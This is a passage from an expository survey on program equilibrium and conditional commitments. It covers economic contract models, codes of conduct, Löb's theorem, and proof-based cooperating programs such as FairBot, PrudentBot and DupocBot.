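If the type is "right", left and right swap places throughout the table. The players would both prefer that they both go in the direction of the type, which gives each of them a payoff of 3.

A designer can arrange this. Player 1 has no reason to lie, since lying reduces player 1's payoff from 3 to 2. If either player refuses to take part, they play without the designer and both choose at random. Player 2 then expects 2.5, so player 2 prefers to take part.

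Contracts cannot achieve the same result. Player 2's action must depend on the type, so player 1 must submit a different contract for each type. Anyone who reads the contract therefore learns the type. Player 2 can exploit this by submitting a contract that leaves both actions open, then choosing after reading player 1's contract. Suppose the type is "left" and player 1 punishes player 2 by going left with probability π. Player 2 expects 4 − π from going left and 5π − 1 from going right. The best punishment is π = 5/6, which makes both equal to 19/6, or about 3.17. Since this is more than 3, player 2 gains by deviating.

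Peters and Szentes conclude that the designer can reach more outcomes because public contracts reveal information about the players who submit them. The designer loses this advantage when the players' types are independent and each player's payoff depends only on that player's own type.

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that players can use conditional commitments to achieve exactly the payoffs that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. Incentive compatible means that no player gains by acting as if they had a different type. Interim individually rational means that each player, knowing only their own type, expects at least the payoff that the others can hold them to.

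The left-or-right example meets all three conditions. Player 1 can punish player 2 by always going against the type. If player 2 does not know the type, either action then yields 4 or −1 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5, which is less than 3. Forges's theorem therefore allows an outcome that Peters and Szentes rule out.

The two results differ because they allow different contracts. Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that Forges prevented an infinite regress by restricting the set of contracts, while Peters and Szentes used a universal set of contracts that players can write as finite texts. The universal set includes the contract that lets player 2 wait, learn the type and then choose. Allowing more contracts gives players more ways to deviate, which can remove equilibria.

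Celik and Peters study contracts without enforceable punishments. Each contract contains an announcement about its author's type and a list that assigns an arrangement to every combination of announcements. If all the lists are the same, the arrangement assigned to the players' announcements takes effect. Otherwise, the contracts are void and everyone chooses freely. A firm that refuses to join a cartel therefore faces ordinary competition, and its rivals cannot commit to selling at a price of zero to punish it. The lists never mention other contracts, which prevents a regress. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still possible without enforceable punishments, because players will defect anyway if the contracts are void.

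In this setting, revealing information can help the players reach an agreement. Celik and Peters describe two firms negotiating a cartel, each of which knows only its own production costs. If firm 2's contract reveals nothing, firm 1's expected profit from refusing to join is about 188.1 when its costs are low and 94.4 when they are high. If the contract partly reveals firm 2's costs, these figures fall to 186 and 94. Firm 1 is better informed, but firm 2 knows this and changes its output in a way that hurts firm 1. Firm 1 is then willing to accept slightly worse terms from the cartel. Reciprocal contracts can therefore achieve some outcomes that are unavailable to a designer who also cannot enforce punishments, though the effect in this example is small.

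### Price guarantees and cartels

Szentes applied definable contracts to markets in which several firms deal with the same customers or workers. Economists call this common agency, with the firms as principals and the customers or workers as agents. In the simplest example, two firms make similar goods at no cost. A customer values one firm's good at 9 and the other's at 8.5, and is equally likely to prefer either firm's good. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10. If the firms simply set prices, they make a joint profit of at most 2.

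Contracts that refer to each other raise the joint profit to 9. If firm 2 has submitted the matching contract, firm 1 charges 9 to customers who say they prefer its good and 10 to everyone else. Otherwise, firm 1 charges nothing. Firm 2's contract does the same with the roles reversed. When both firms submit these contracts, customers pay 9 for a good worth 9 to them. A firm that deviates makes no profit because its rival gives its good away. Szentes constructs the two contracts from templates with two blanks, one for the number of each template.

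Szentes proves that firms selling identical goods can reach the monopoly outcome by using contracts that depend on their competitors' contracts. Without such contracts, competition leads to an efficient outcome, so Szentes recommends prohibiting them in these markets. In another example, such contracts make customers better off, but the example requires firms in unrelated businesses to condition on each other's contracts, which Szentes considers unrealistic.

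Szentes also reviews evidence on price guarantees. A 1991 study by Hess and Gerstner found that after the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie promised to match competitors' prices in North Carolina, it and its rival Food Lion coordinated their prices, at their customers' expense. Later studies also found that price matching usually weakens competition, but most found no such effect from promises to beat a competitor's price. This evidence supports the theory only indirectly, because a price-matching promise depends on a competitor's posted price, while the contracts in Szentes's model depend on the competitor's whole policy. Reciprocal tax agreements are closer to the model, since each state's exemption depends on the other state's rules, but Szentes and Peters use them only as illustrations.

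### Codes of conduct and noisy signals

All these models assume that players, or their contracts, can read the other side's commitment exactly. Levine and Pesendorfer relaxed this assumption in a 2007 paper on how cooperation evolves through imitation. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2012) describes the 2007 paper's idea that a strategy has an evolutionary advantage if it can recognise itself, help its copies and harm other strategies. Players receive only a signal of whether their opponent uses the same strategy. If the signal is accurate, a kind of folk theorem holds for symmetric two-player games.

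Block and Levine extended the model to more players and to players in different roles. Each player chooses a code of conduct, which specifies how everyone should respond to the signals they receive. The chosen codes determine how likely each signal is. A code specifies responses to signals, never directly to other codes, so the definition is not circular.

Block and Levine's 2015 version of the paper works through a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6 for exploiting, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Each player receives a warning with probability p if the two codes are the same and with probability q if they differ. The proposed code is to defect after a warning and cooperate otherwise. Two players who follow it expect 5 − 4p each. A player who always defects expects 6(1 − q) + q, or 6 − 5q. Following the code is therefore an equilibrium if

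q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

If there are no false alarms (p = 0), the signal must expose a deviator at least 20 per cent of the time. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the minimum is 50 per cent.

Much weaker signals are enough if the players meet repeatedly, even if they know which round is the last. Suppose players who receive a warning always defect, and the others cooperate until someone defects. The best deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The deviator gains 1 if the opponent has received no warning, but loses the benefits of cooperation in every round if the opponent has been warned. With no false alarms and T ≥ 2 rounds, the code is an equilibrium if q ≥ 1/(4T + 2). This threshold is 10 per cent for two rounds and about 0.25 per cent for a hundred.

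Block and Levine use the same idea to prove a more general theorem about repeated games in which players observe each other's actions only through private, noisy signals. Game theorists already knew of approximate equilibria for these games, in which a player can gain only slightly by deviating. A small chance of being caught and punished outweighs such a gain. Cooperation therefore survives a lot of noise in long games, but in a one-shot game it requires a fairly informative signal. The general theorem covers a smaller set of payoffs than an ordinary folk theorem.

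These results depend on deviators being unable to disguise themselves. If a player could write a code that defects but produces the same signals as the cooperative code, q would equal p, and the condition for the one-shot game would fail for every p below 1. Block and Levine assume that every deviation makes a warning more likely. They have in mind poker players whose faces give them away and suspects who slip up under questioning.

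Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, consider groups in which only some of the other players can see each player's code. They assume that those who can see a code always detect a deviation, and that all players can make public announcements without directly reducing their payoffs. A folk theorem holds if at least two others can observe each player. With only one observer, a deviator could accuse the observer, and the rest of the group would not know whom to punish. A second observer's accusation lets the group identify the deviator. Observers have a reason to report honestly because the code of conduct also covers announcements, which makes a false report a deviation that others can detect.

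## Cooperation through proofs, 2013 and 2014

CliqueBot and the equilibrium contracts of Peters and Szentes work by comparing texts. FairBot instead searches for a proof of what its opponent will do. The idea came from researchers outside economics who wanted to know how an AI system should make decisions when others can predict them.

### From a forum puzzle to a workshop

In 2010 the software engineer Vladimir Slepnev posted two puzzles on the online forum LessWrong, under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program checks every proof up to some enormous length for one showing that the program itself returns 1. It returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. In the second, two programs that can read each other's code play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each looks for a proof that both will give the same output, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The two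 programs may use different proof systems and limits on proof length.

Slepnev answered that the single program returns 1 and that the two programs cooperate. Slepnev had been studying the logic for only four days and warned that the argument might be wrong. After another reader asked for the details, Slepnev posted them on the forum's wiki under the name Cousin it. The details follow the proof of Löb's theorem and track the length of each proof.

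The puzzle about two programs formalized a strategy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky and others on the forum wanted a theory of rational choice that would handle Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players exchange source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. In both, a player's choice affects the outcome partly through someone else's prediction of it.

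MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history based on interviews with the researchers, traces the steps that followed. In December 2011 Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov published a formal model of one of the forum's decision theories. Two months later Nisan Stiennon applied the model to sentences of Peano Arithmetic in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, which includes a formula playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in Madison, Wisconsin, then tried to formalise another of the theories. Slepnev found a fatal flaw in the resulting program, Masquerade, and LaVictoire fixed it by letting the program move up through a series of progressively stronger proof systems.

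LaVictoire presented Masquerade at MIRI's workshop in April 2013. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the workshop lasted three weeks and had 12 participants, five of whom stayed throughout. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software there that works out how such programs play against each other, and near the end of the workshop Paul Christiano found the program the group named PrudentBot. LaVictoire posted a draft of the paper in June 2013 and a corrected version in January 2014. A shorter version appeared at an AI conference workshop that summer.

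### Löb's theorem

Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem with a sentence that states its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that states its own provability. Löb answered him three years later with a more general result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

Write PA for Peano Arithmetic, and □A for the sentence of arithmetic that states that PA proves A. An arrow means "if … then". Löb's theorem is:

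If PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A.

PA can prove □A → A only for sentences A that it also proves. This is surprising because □A → A means only that if PA proves A, then A is true, and everyone who trusts PA believes this about every sentence. If A is the false sentence "0 = 1", then □A → A means that PA never proves 0 = 1, which is equivalent to PA being consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA could prove this only if it also proved 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

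The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that it proves it, because checking a proof is a calculation.
- PA proves that whenever X and X → Y are both provable, Y is provable too.
- PA proves that whenever X is provable, □X is provable too.

Suppose that PA proves □A → A. Gödel's technique for self-reference gives a sentence B that means "if PA proves B, then A". In symbols, PA proves that B is equivalent to □B → A. PA then proves A as follows.

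1. If B is provable, then so is □B → A, because the two are equivalent.
2. If B is provable, then □B is provable as well.
3. From □B → A and □B, A follows. So if B is provable, A is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □B → □A.
4. By assumption, PA proves □A → A. It therefore proves □B → A.
5. B is equivalent to □B → A, so PA proves B.
6. PA therefore proves □B, and by step 4 it proves A.

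### FairBot

In pseudocode, the program is:

```
FairBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

FairBot needs its own text to state what it is looking for, and it can get it by quining, as CliqueBot does. A search through all possible proofs would never end if no proof existed. The 2014 papers therefore let programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether PA proves a given sentence. A practical version would stop at some maximum proof length, and LaVictoire and colleagues cover this case with versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

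FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and a sound system proves only true statements. FairBot therefore defects against any opponent that defects against it.

Two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 and could do better only by getting 5, which no program gets from an unexploitable opponent. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium if they cooperate, but it is not obvious that they do. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that each seems to be waiting to prove something about the other, which is also waiting.

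Löb's theorem resolves this when the programs are copies. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA proves A, then FairBot cooperates by definition, so A is true. This implication, □A → A, is itself provable in PA because it follows from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves A, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. A is equivalent to its own provability, like the sentence in Henkin's question.

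The programs don't have to be identical, although this short proof makes it look as though they do. LaVictoire and colleagues also give a proof that treats them as different programs, FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The proof has four steps.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves that FairBot 1 does, so PA proves □A → B. For the same reason it proves □B → A.
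2. If PA proves "A and B", then it proves A and it proves B.
3. Combining these, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

This proof does not depend on how the two programs are written. McAfee described CliqueBot in the language of mathematical logic and Howard wrote it in BASIC, so their versions would have defected against each other. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that FairBots written in those two ways would cooperate. In the earlier example, two players who each picked one of ten versions of CliqueBot could expect a payoff of only 1.2. With ten versions of FairBot, they would each get 3 every time.

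The programs can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. It is enough that both systems prove all the theorems of a common core, that Löb's theorem applies to this core, and that the core can prove that both systems prove its theorems. Outside the core, the two systems may contradict each other. LaVictoire and colleagues mention that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. With a false axiom, however, FairBot is no longer protected against exploitation. A program that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction will always defect, but the FairBot with the false axiom would use that axiom to prove that the program cooperates.

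Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

### Why the programs do not both defect

Mutual defection looks just as consistent with the definition of FairBot. If neither program finds a proof, both defect, as their code requires.

The difference is that FairBot cooperates when a proof exists and defects when none does. PA can confirm that a proof exists by checking it, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that any sentence lacks a proof. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so such a result would establish PA's consistency, which a consistent PA cannot prove. A proof that one FairBot cooperates therefore leads to a proof that the other does, but no such chain leads to defection. The default action also matters. If two programs instead cooperate unless PA proves that the opponent defects, Löb's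 theorem applies to the sentence that both defect, and they do.

FairBot avoids the ambiguity that Rubinstein found in "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates" by replacing "my opponent cooperates" with "I can prove that my opponent cooperates", which settles the outcome. More generally, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that if a sentence's definition mentions the sentence itself only inside □, the definition has exactly one solution, apart from differences in wording. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had earlier looked for stable combinations of programs that respond directly to each other's outputs, but, as LaVictoire and colleagues note, many interesting cases have several such combinations or none.

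FairBot can also cooperate with a very different program, provided PA can prove that the program will cooperate in return, whereas Rapoport's earlier argument for cooperation required players to know that they were alike. Douglas Hofstadter later called Rapoport's way of reasoning "superrationality".

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. The researchers objected that this treats anything that happens to be harmless as a partner. Announcing *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* on the forum, LaVictoire said he did not want a program to make concessions to rocks for not falling on it.

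The paper's example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. Staying at home would protect other people from infection. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, at the risk of a wider outbreak, but this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends in return for the virus not mutating. LaVictoire added that a player who cares about the other side's welfare may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, in which case the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

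PrudentBot therefore adds a test that involves DefectBot, the program that always defects, and PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

```
PrudentBot(opponent's text):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PrudentBot, like FairBot, is unexploitable because it requires the opponent to cooperate. The test involving DefectBot checks whether the opponent ever defects. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. PrudentBot thus exploits bad play in this case, which Binmore had insisted a rational player should be able to do.

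FairBot passes the test only because PrudentBot uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. A proof that FairBot defects must therefore show that PA has no proof of this false sentence, and hence that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. The same obstacle arises when PrudentBot meets its own copy, so if it used plain PA for both tests, it would defect against both FairBot and itself. A system much stronger than PA+1 also works, and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no extra risk.

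The next table gives the payoffs when each program on the left meets each program along the top, including a copy of itself.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
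| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

PrudentBot has the highest total here, though another set of opponents could change the ranking.

FairBot and PrudentBot also form an equilibrium with each other, since neither can be exploited and they cooperate. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that this is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the two players could not both gain even by changing strategies together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because its only equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

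### Modal agents and their levels

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class that the paper calls modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about the opponent's actions, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Logicians study statements of this kind in provability logic, a branch of modal logic with □ as its special symbol. In that notation, with X for the opponent, the two definitions are:

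FairBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with FairBot)

PrudentBot cooperates with X ↔ □(X cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(PA is consistent → X defects against DefectBot)

The double arrow means "if and only if". The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses provability in PA+1, because proving a sentence in PA+1 is the same as proving in PA that the sentence follows from PA's consistency.

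The list of simpler agents prevents an infinite regress. FairBot has rank 0 because its formula mentions no other agent, while PrudentBot has rank 1 because its formula mentions DefectBot, which has rank 0. The paper proves that PrudentBot needs this reference to another agent. If a rank-0 agent provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. The rank-0 agent's choice depends only on how its opponent treats it, and FairBot now treats it the same way CooperateBot does, so it must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

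Participants at the 2013 workshop nicknamed matches between modal agents "modal combat". Arbital's *Modal combat* mentions a quick way to find their outcomes, which doesn't require searching for proofs. The method assigns every sentence a truth value at level 0, level 1, level 2 and so on. The provability statement □A is true at a level if A is true at every lower level.

Level 0 has no levels below it, so □A is true there for every A, including contradictions. It describes an imaginary case in which PA is inconsistent. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and each further level makes one more system in the series consistent. In reality all these systems are consistent, so the actual outcome is where the values settle as the levels rise, which always happens after finitely many levels. A sentence true at every level is provable in PA, and a sentence true from level 1 upwards is provable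 in PA+1.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **FairBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, where everything counts as provable. At level 1 it would cooperate only if DefectBot had cooperated at level 0. DefectBot never cooperates, so FairBot defects from level 1 onwards.

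When FairBot plays PrudentBot, both programs cooperate at level 0, so each meets the other's requirement for cooperation at level 1, and so on upwards. PrudentBot also requires FairBot to defect against DefectBot at all lower levels, but this test uses PA+1, which excludes level 0. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every other level, so both programs cooperate throughout. If the test used PA, it would include level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot would then fail the test, and PrudentBot would defect from level 1 onwards.

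CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at every level. This doesn't affect PrudentBot's move at level 1, because the only lower level is level 0, which the test ignores. At level 2 the test covers level 1, so CooperateBot fails it. PrudentBot defects at level 2 and every higher level, so it actually defects against CooperateBot.

Each entry depends only on entries at lower levels, so the table can be filled in only one way. Bárász and Herreshoff's software finds such outcomes automatically. According to LaVictoire's announcement, the group found nothing better than Masquerade until they had this software. Masquerade met most of the requirements for PrudentBot but did not cooperate with the original FairBot.

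### Behaviour instead of text

Suppose PA proves that two programs, Y and Z, take the same action against every opponent. PA can then prove the same things about Z's actions as about Y's. A modal agent's action depends only on such proofs, so it takes the same action against Y and Z, however much their source code differs.

CliqueBot fails this condition because it cooperates with its exact copy but defects against a version with an extra space, even if PA can prove that the two versions always act alike. Therefore, no formula of provability logic can describe CliqueBot. Modal agents implement the weaker version of Peters and Szentes's idea, which relies on what a proof system can prove. If two programs act alike but PA cannot prove it, a modal agent may treat them differently.

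The outcome of a match between two modal agents also depends only on their formulas. An early draft of the paper did not properly establish this. According to MIRI, Benja Fallenstein noticed the gap in December 2013 and supplied the corrections for the January version.

### Three obstacles to a best program

No program gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent, because for any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Such an opponent may defect against X because of an irrelevant feature of X's text. Modal agents cannot do this, but the paper gives three reasons why it is still hard to define the best modal agent, whether PrudentBot or another program.

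One is that modal agents can still reward or punish each other for how they treat third parties. If two modal agents treat even one other modal agent differently, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 from TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. Adding four TrollBots to the earlier table would raise CooperateBot's total to 18 and PrudentBot's to 17, moving CooperateBot from worst in the table to best. The authors thought nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no formal criterion for excluding it.

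JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. An opponent can get 5 against JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else, including JustBot. This is the best choice here, but no modal agent can make it. JustBot and FairBot cooperate under exactly the same condition, and modal agents ignore differences in wording, so they must treat the two alike.

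The remaining obstacle is that each modal agent can look only a limited number of levels up. For any number K, there is a program called WaitFairBot that defects at every level up to K, exactly as DefectBot does. Above level K it behaves like FairBot and cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at level K and every level since. If K is large enough, a modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have started defecting before WaitFairBot can cooperate, and both then defect at all higher levels. CooperateBot, by contrast, gets a payoff of 3 against WaitFairBot.

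The paper omits the full proof of this claim, but a footnote outlines how to construct it. In September 2013 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that the proof was harder than LaVictoire had expected, and Herreshoff's repair grew so long that LaVictoire removed it.

A reader of LaVictoire's announcement suggested that programs might cooperate by default when their proof search fails against an opponent with very long code. Others replied that players would then submit programs that defect but are too complicated for anyone to prove that they do. FairBot instead defects by default, which gives a player who wants its cooperation a reason to submit a program that is easy to analyse.

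### What the authors claimed

LaVictoire and colleagues claim that players can cooperate in equilibrium by submitting programs from a natural class, without agreeing beforehand on the exact program text. The claim concerns which programs cooperate, since Tennenholtz's folk theorem already included mutual cooperation as an equilibrium outcome. A pair of DefectBots is also still an equilibrium, so players need some reason to submit a FairBot or a PrudentBot, though they no longer need to choose the same version.

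The authors ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They describe the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as artificial, and add that even the versions with limited searches might need impossibly long computations. They see no direct implications for people, whose ability to read each other only slightly resembles reading source code. Governments and companies may be closer to the model, but the authors do not think applying the theorems to them would be straightforward either. They conclude that the theorems show a more advanced approach to decision theory is possible, but do not show that it is practical.

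LaVictoire's assessment, which MIRI quotes, was somewhat more hopeful. LaVictoire compared modal combat to the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used to study the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both are simplified settings for studying why cooperation might be beneficial. LaVictoire also took the results as a philosophical hint that good communication can allow cooperation without the usual costs of enforcement, and that rational agents have an incentive to be simple and easy to verify. Those conclusions go beyond the theorems, which assume that each program can read the other perfectly and that its player cannot override it.

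Several of the paper's open problems concern games other than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for similar players to aim for in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other games have several reasonable outcomes. In the Battle of the Sexes, two programs modelled on FairBot might each search for a proof that the other will accept the outcome that favours its own player. Löb's theorem does not help here, because the programs are trying to prove different sentences and a proof of one does not lead to a proof of the other. According to the paper, programs like FairBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem of this kind but do not show how to solve it.

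Bargaining is harder with more players. In the paper's example, three agents who can read each other's source code must divide a prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on the split. Any two can form a majority and exclude the third, who can then try to win one of them over with a better offer.

The authors also asked what happens if programs reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Programs could then randomise their actions, which raises bargaining problems even in two-player games. The conference version adds that more realistic agents might be uncertain about each other's algorithms and combine deduction with learning from evidence. LaVictoire and colleagues expected their results to apply to such agents only to the extent that deduction remains an important part of the agents' reasoning.

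## Proof search with limited computing power, 2016 to 2026

The programs that LaVictoire and colleagues described in 2014 rely on an oracle, so they cannot run on any computer. A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it considers.

A limit on proof length changes the results as well as the running time, because a true statement may have no proof within the limit. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If CupodBot considers only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because ten characters are too few to prove anything about DefectBot's code. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

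The argument for cooperation therefore needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. LaVictoire and colleagues had pointed to such versions, and Critch (2016) proved a general one, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published in 2019.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

The theorem concerns a statement p(k) that depends on a number k, such as "two programs with a proof limit of k cooperate". In the simplest case, it is:

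If the system proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true", then for some threshold K it also proves "p(k) is true for every k above K".

The general version replaces the limit of k characters with any computable limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Critch and colleagues list what the proof system must be able to do:

- It can express every computable function.
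- It can write the number k in about log k characters, as ordinary decimal notation does.
- It allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.
- It can check its own proofs cheaply. If a proof has k characters, another proof, at most some fixed multiple of k characters long, verifies it.

The proof follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem but adds up the characters at each step.

1. For each k, Gödel's technique gives a sentence B(k) that means "if B(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)".
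2. Suppose B(k) does have such a proof. The system can check it, which takes at most a fixed multiple of √k characters. Putting B(k) together with the result of the check gives a proof of p(k). For large k, the whole proof has fewer than k characters.
3. By assumption, p(k) is then true. So if B(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, p(k) is true, which is what B(k) states. The system can carry out this reasoning for all large k at once, so it has a single proof that B(k) holds for all of them.
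4. That single proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k adds only the few characters needed to write k. Since √k grows faster than log k, B(k) has a proof of at most √k characters once k is large enough.
5. By step 3, p(k) is true for every such k, and the system can prove this too.

The fourth step is why the limit does not block cooperation. One general argument covers every limit, so a program with a larger limit can reason about an opponent with a larger limit without needing a much longer proof. Raising k from a million to a billion adds only three digits each time the proof mentions k. The proof has to write k in digits because the plainest notation for Peano Arithmetic writes a number as that many steps up from zero, and writing k that way would use up the limit.

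### Two DupocBots

DupocBot is FairBot with a proof limit. Its name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

```
DupocBot(k)(opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k characters shows
       "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The proof system can prove this implication for every k from the program's code. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. If the system is sound, the two programs cooperate for all such k.

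DupocBot is unexploitable at every limit, for the same reason as FairBot, so two copies with a high enough limit form a program equilibrium. Few people expect them to cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two copies would do, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof and both programs would defect. Most of them imagined that each program would have to prove that the other proves that it proves something, in an endless chain that could not fit in a proof of limited length.

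DupocBot also cooperates with many programs that are not copies of it. Critch's theorem covers, roughly, any opponent that cooperates whenever it can easily verify that the other program will cooperate. Like FairBot, DupocBot therefore rewards programs for being easy to analyse.

The result also holds with some randomness. Suppose each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and defects otherwise. When q is at least one half and the proof limit is large enough, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. With q = 0.9, these figures are 0.8 and 0.81.

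### Two doubts about the theorem

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold might be useless in practice. Peano Arithmetic has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. If the threshold were one of these, no real program could have a high enough limit. Later statements of the theorem rule this out by first requiring the threshold to be an ordinary whole number, then using the formal system only to prove p(k) for k above it. They do not specify how large the number is.

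A more serious problem emerged in July 2026. Levine had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit a list of open problems. While checking one of them, the model found a gap in Critch's published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July.

Levine does not describe the gap, but writes that the theorem requires "internal domination". This wording points to the comparison of lengths in the second and fourth steps above. The proof limit must outgrow the length of the proofs, and the system itself must be able to prove that it does, because the system has to carry out the argument.

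A limit can outgrow log k even when Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it does. For example, a limit could equal k as long as no number up to k encodes a proof of a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic, and almost stop growing if one does. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, this limit always equals k, but Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that it outgrows log k, because doing so would prove its own consistency. This would matter little for DupocBot, whose limit is k, because Peano Arithmetic can easily prove that k outgrows log k. The system must also be able to prove how much work it takes to check its own proofs, which is much harder to establish.

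### Programs that do the opposite of what they seem to

CupodBot, whose name stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. Two CupodBots with a high enough search limit still defect against each other, as they would with unlimited searches, even though CupodBot's rule looks friendlier than DupocBot's.

Critch and colleagues also study programs that look for proofs of conditional statements. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other. A proof that both cooperate would need only a few more lines to prove the conditional statement, and would therefore make both cooperate. This makes mutual cooperation self-fulfilling in the sense that the bounded theorem requires. Critch and colleagues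 apply the theorem with a limit of k/2 instead of k to leave room for the extra lines. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other.

DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") is meant to prevent exploitation. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues present its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer, but Duclaux and colleagues showed four years later that this answer is wrong.

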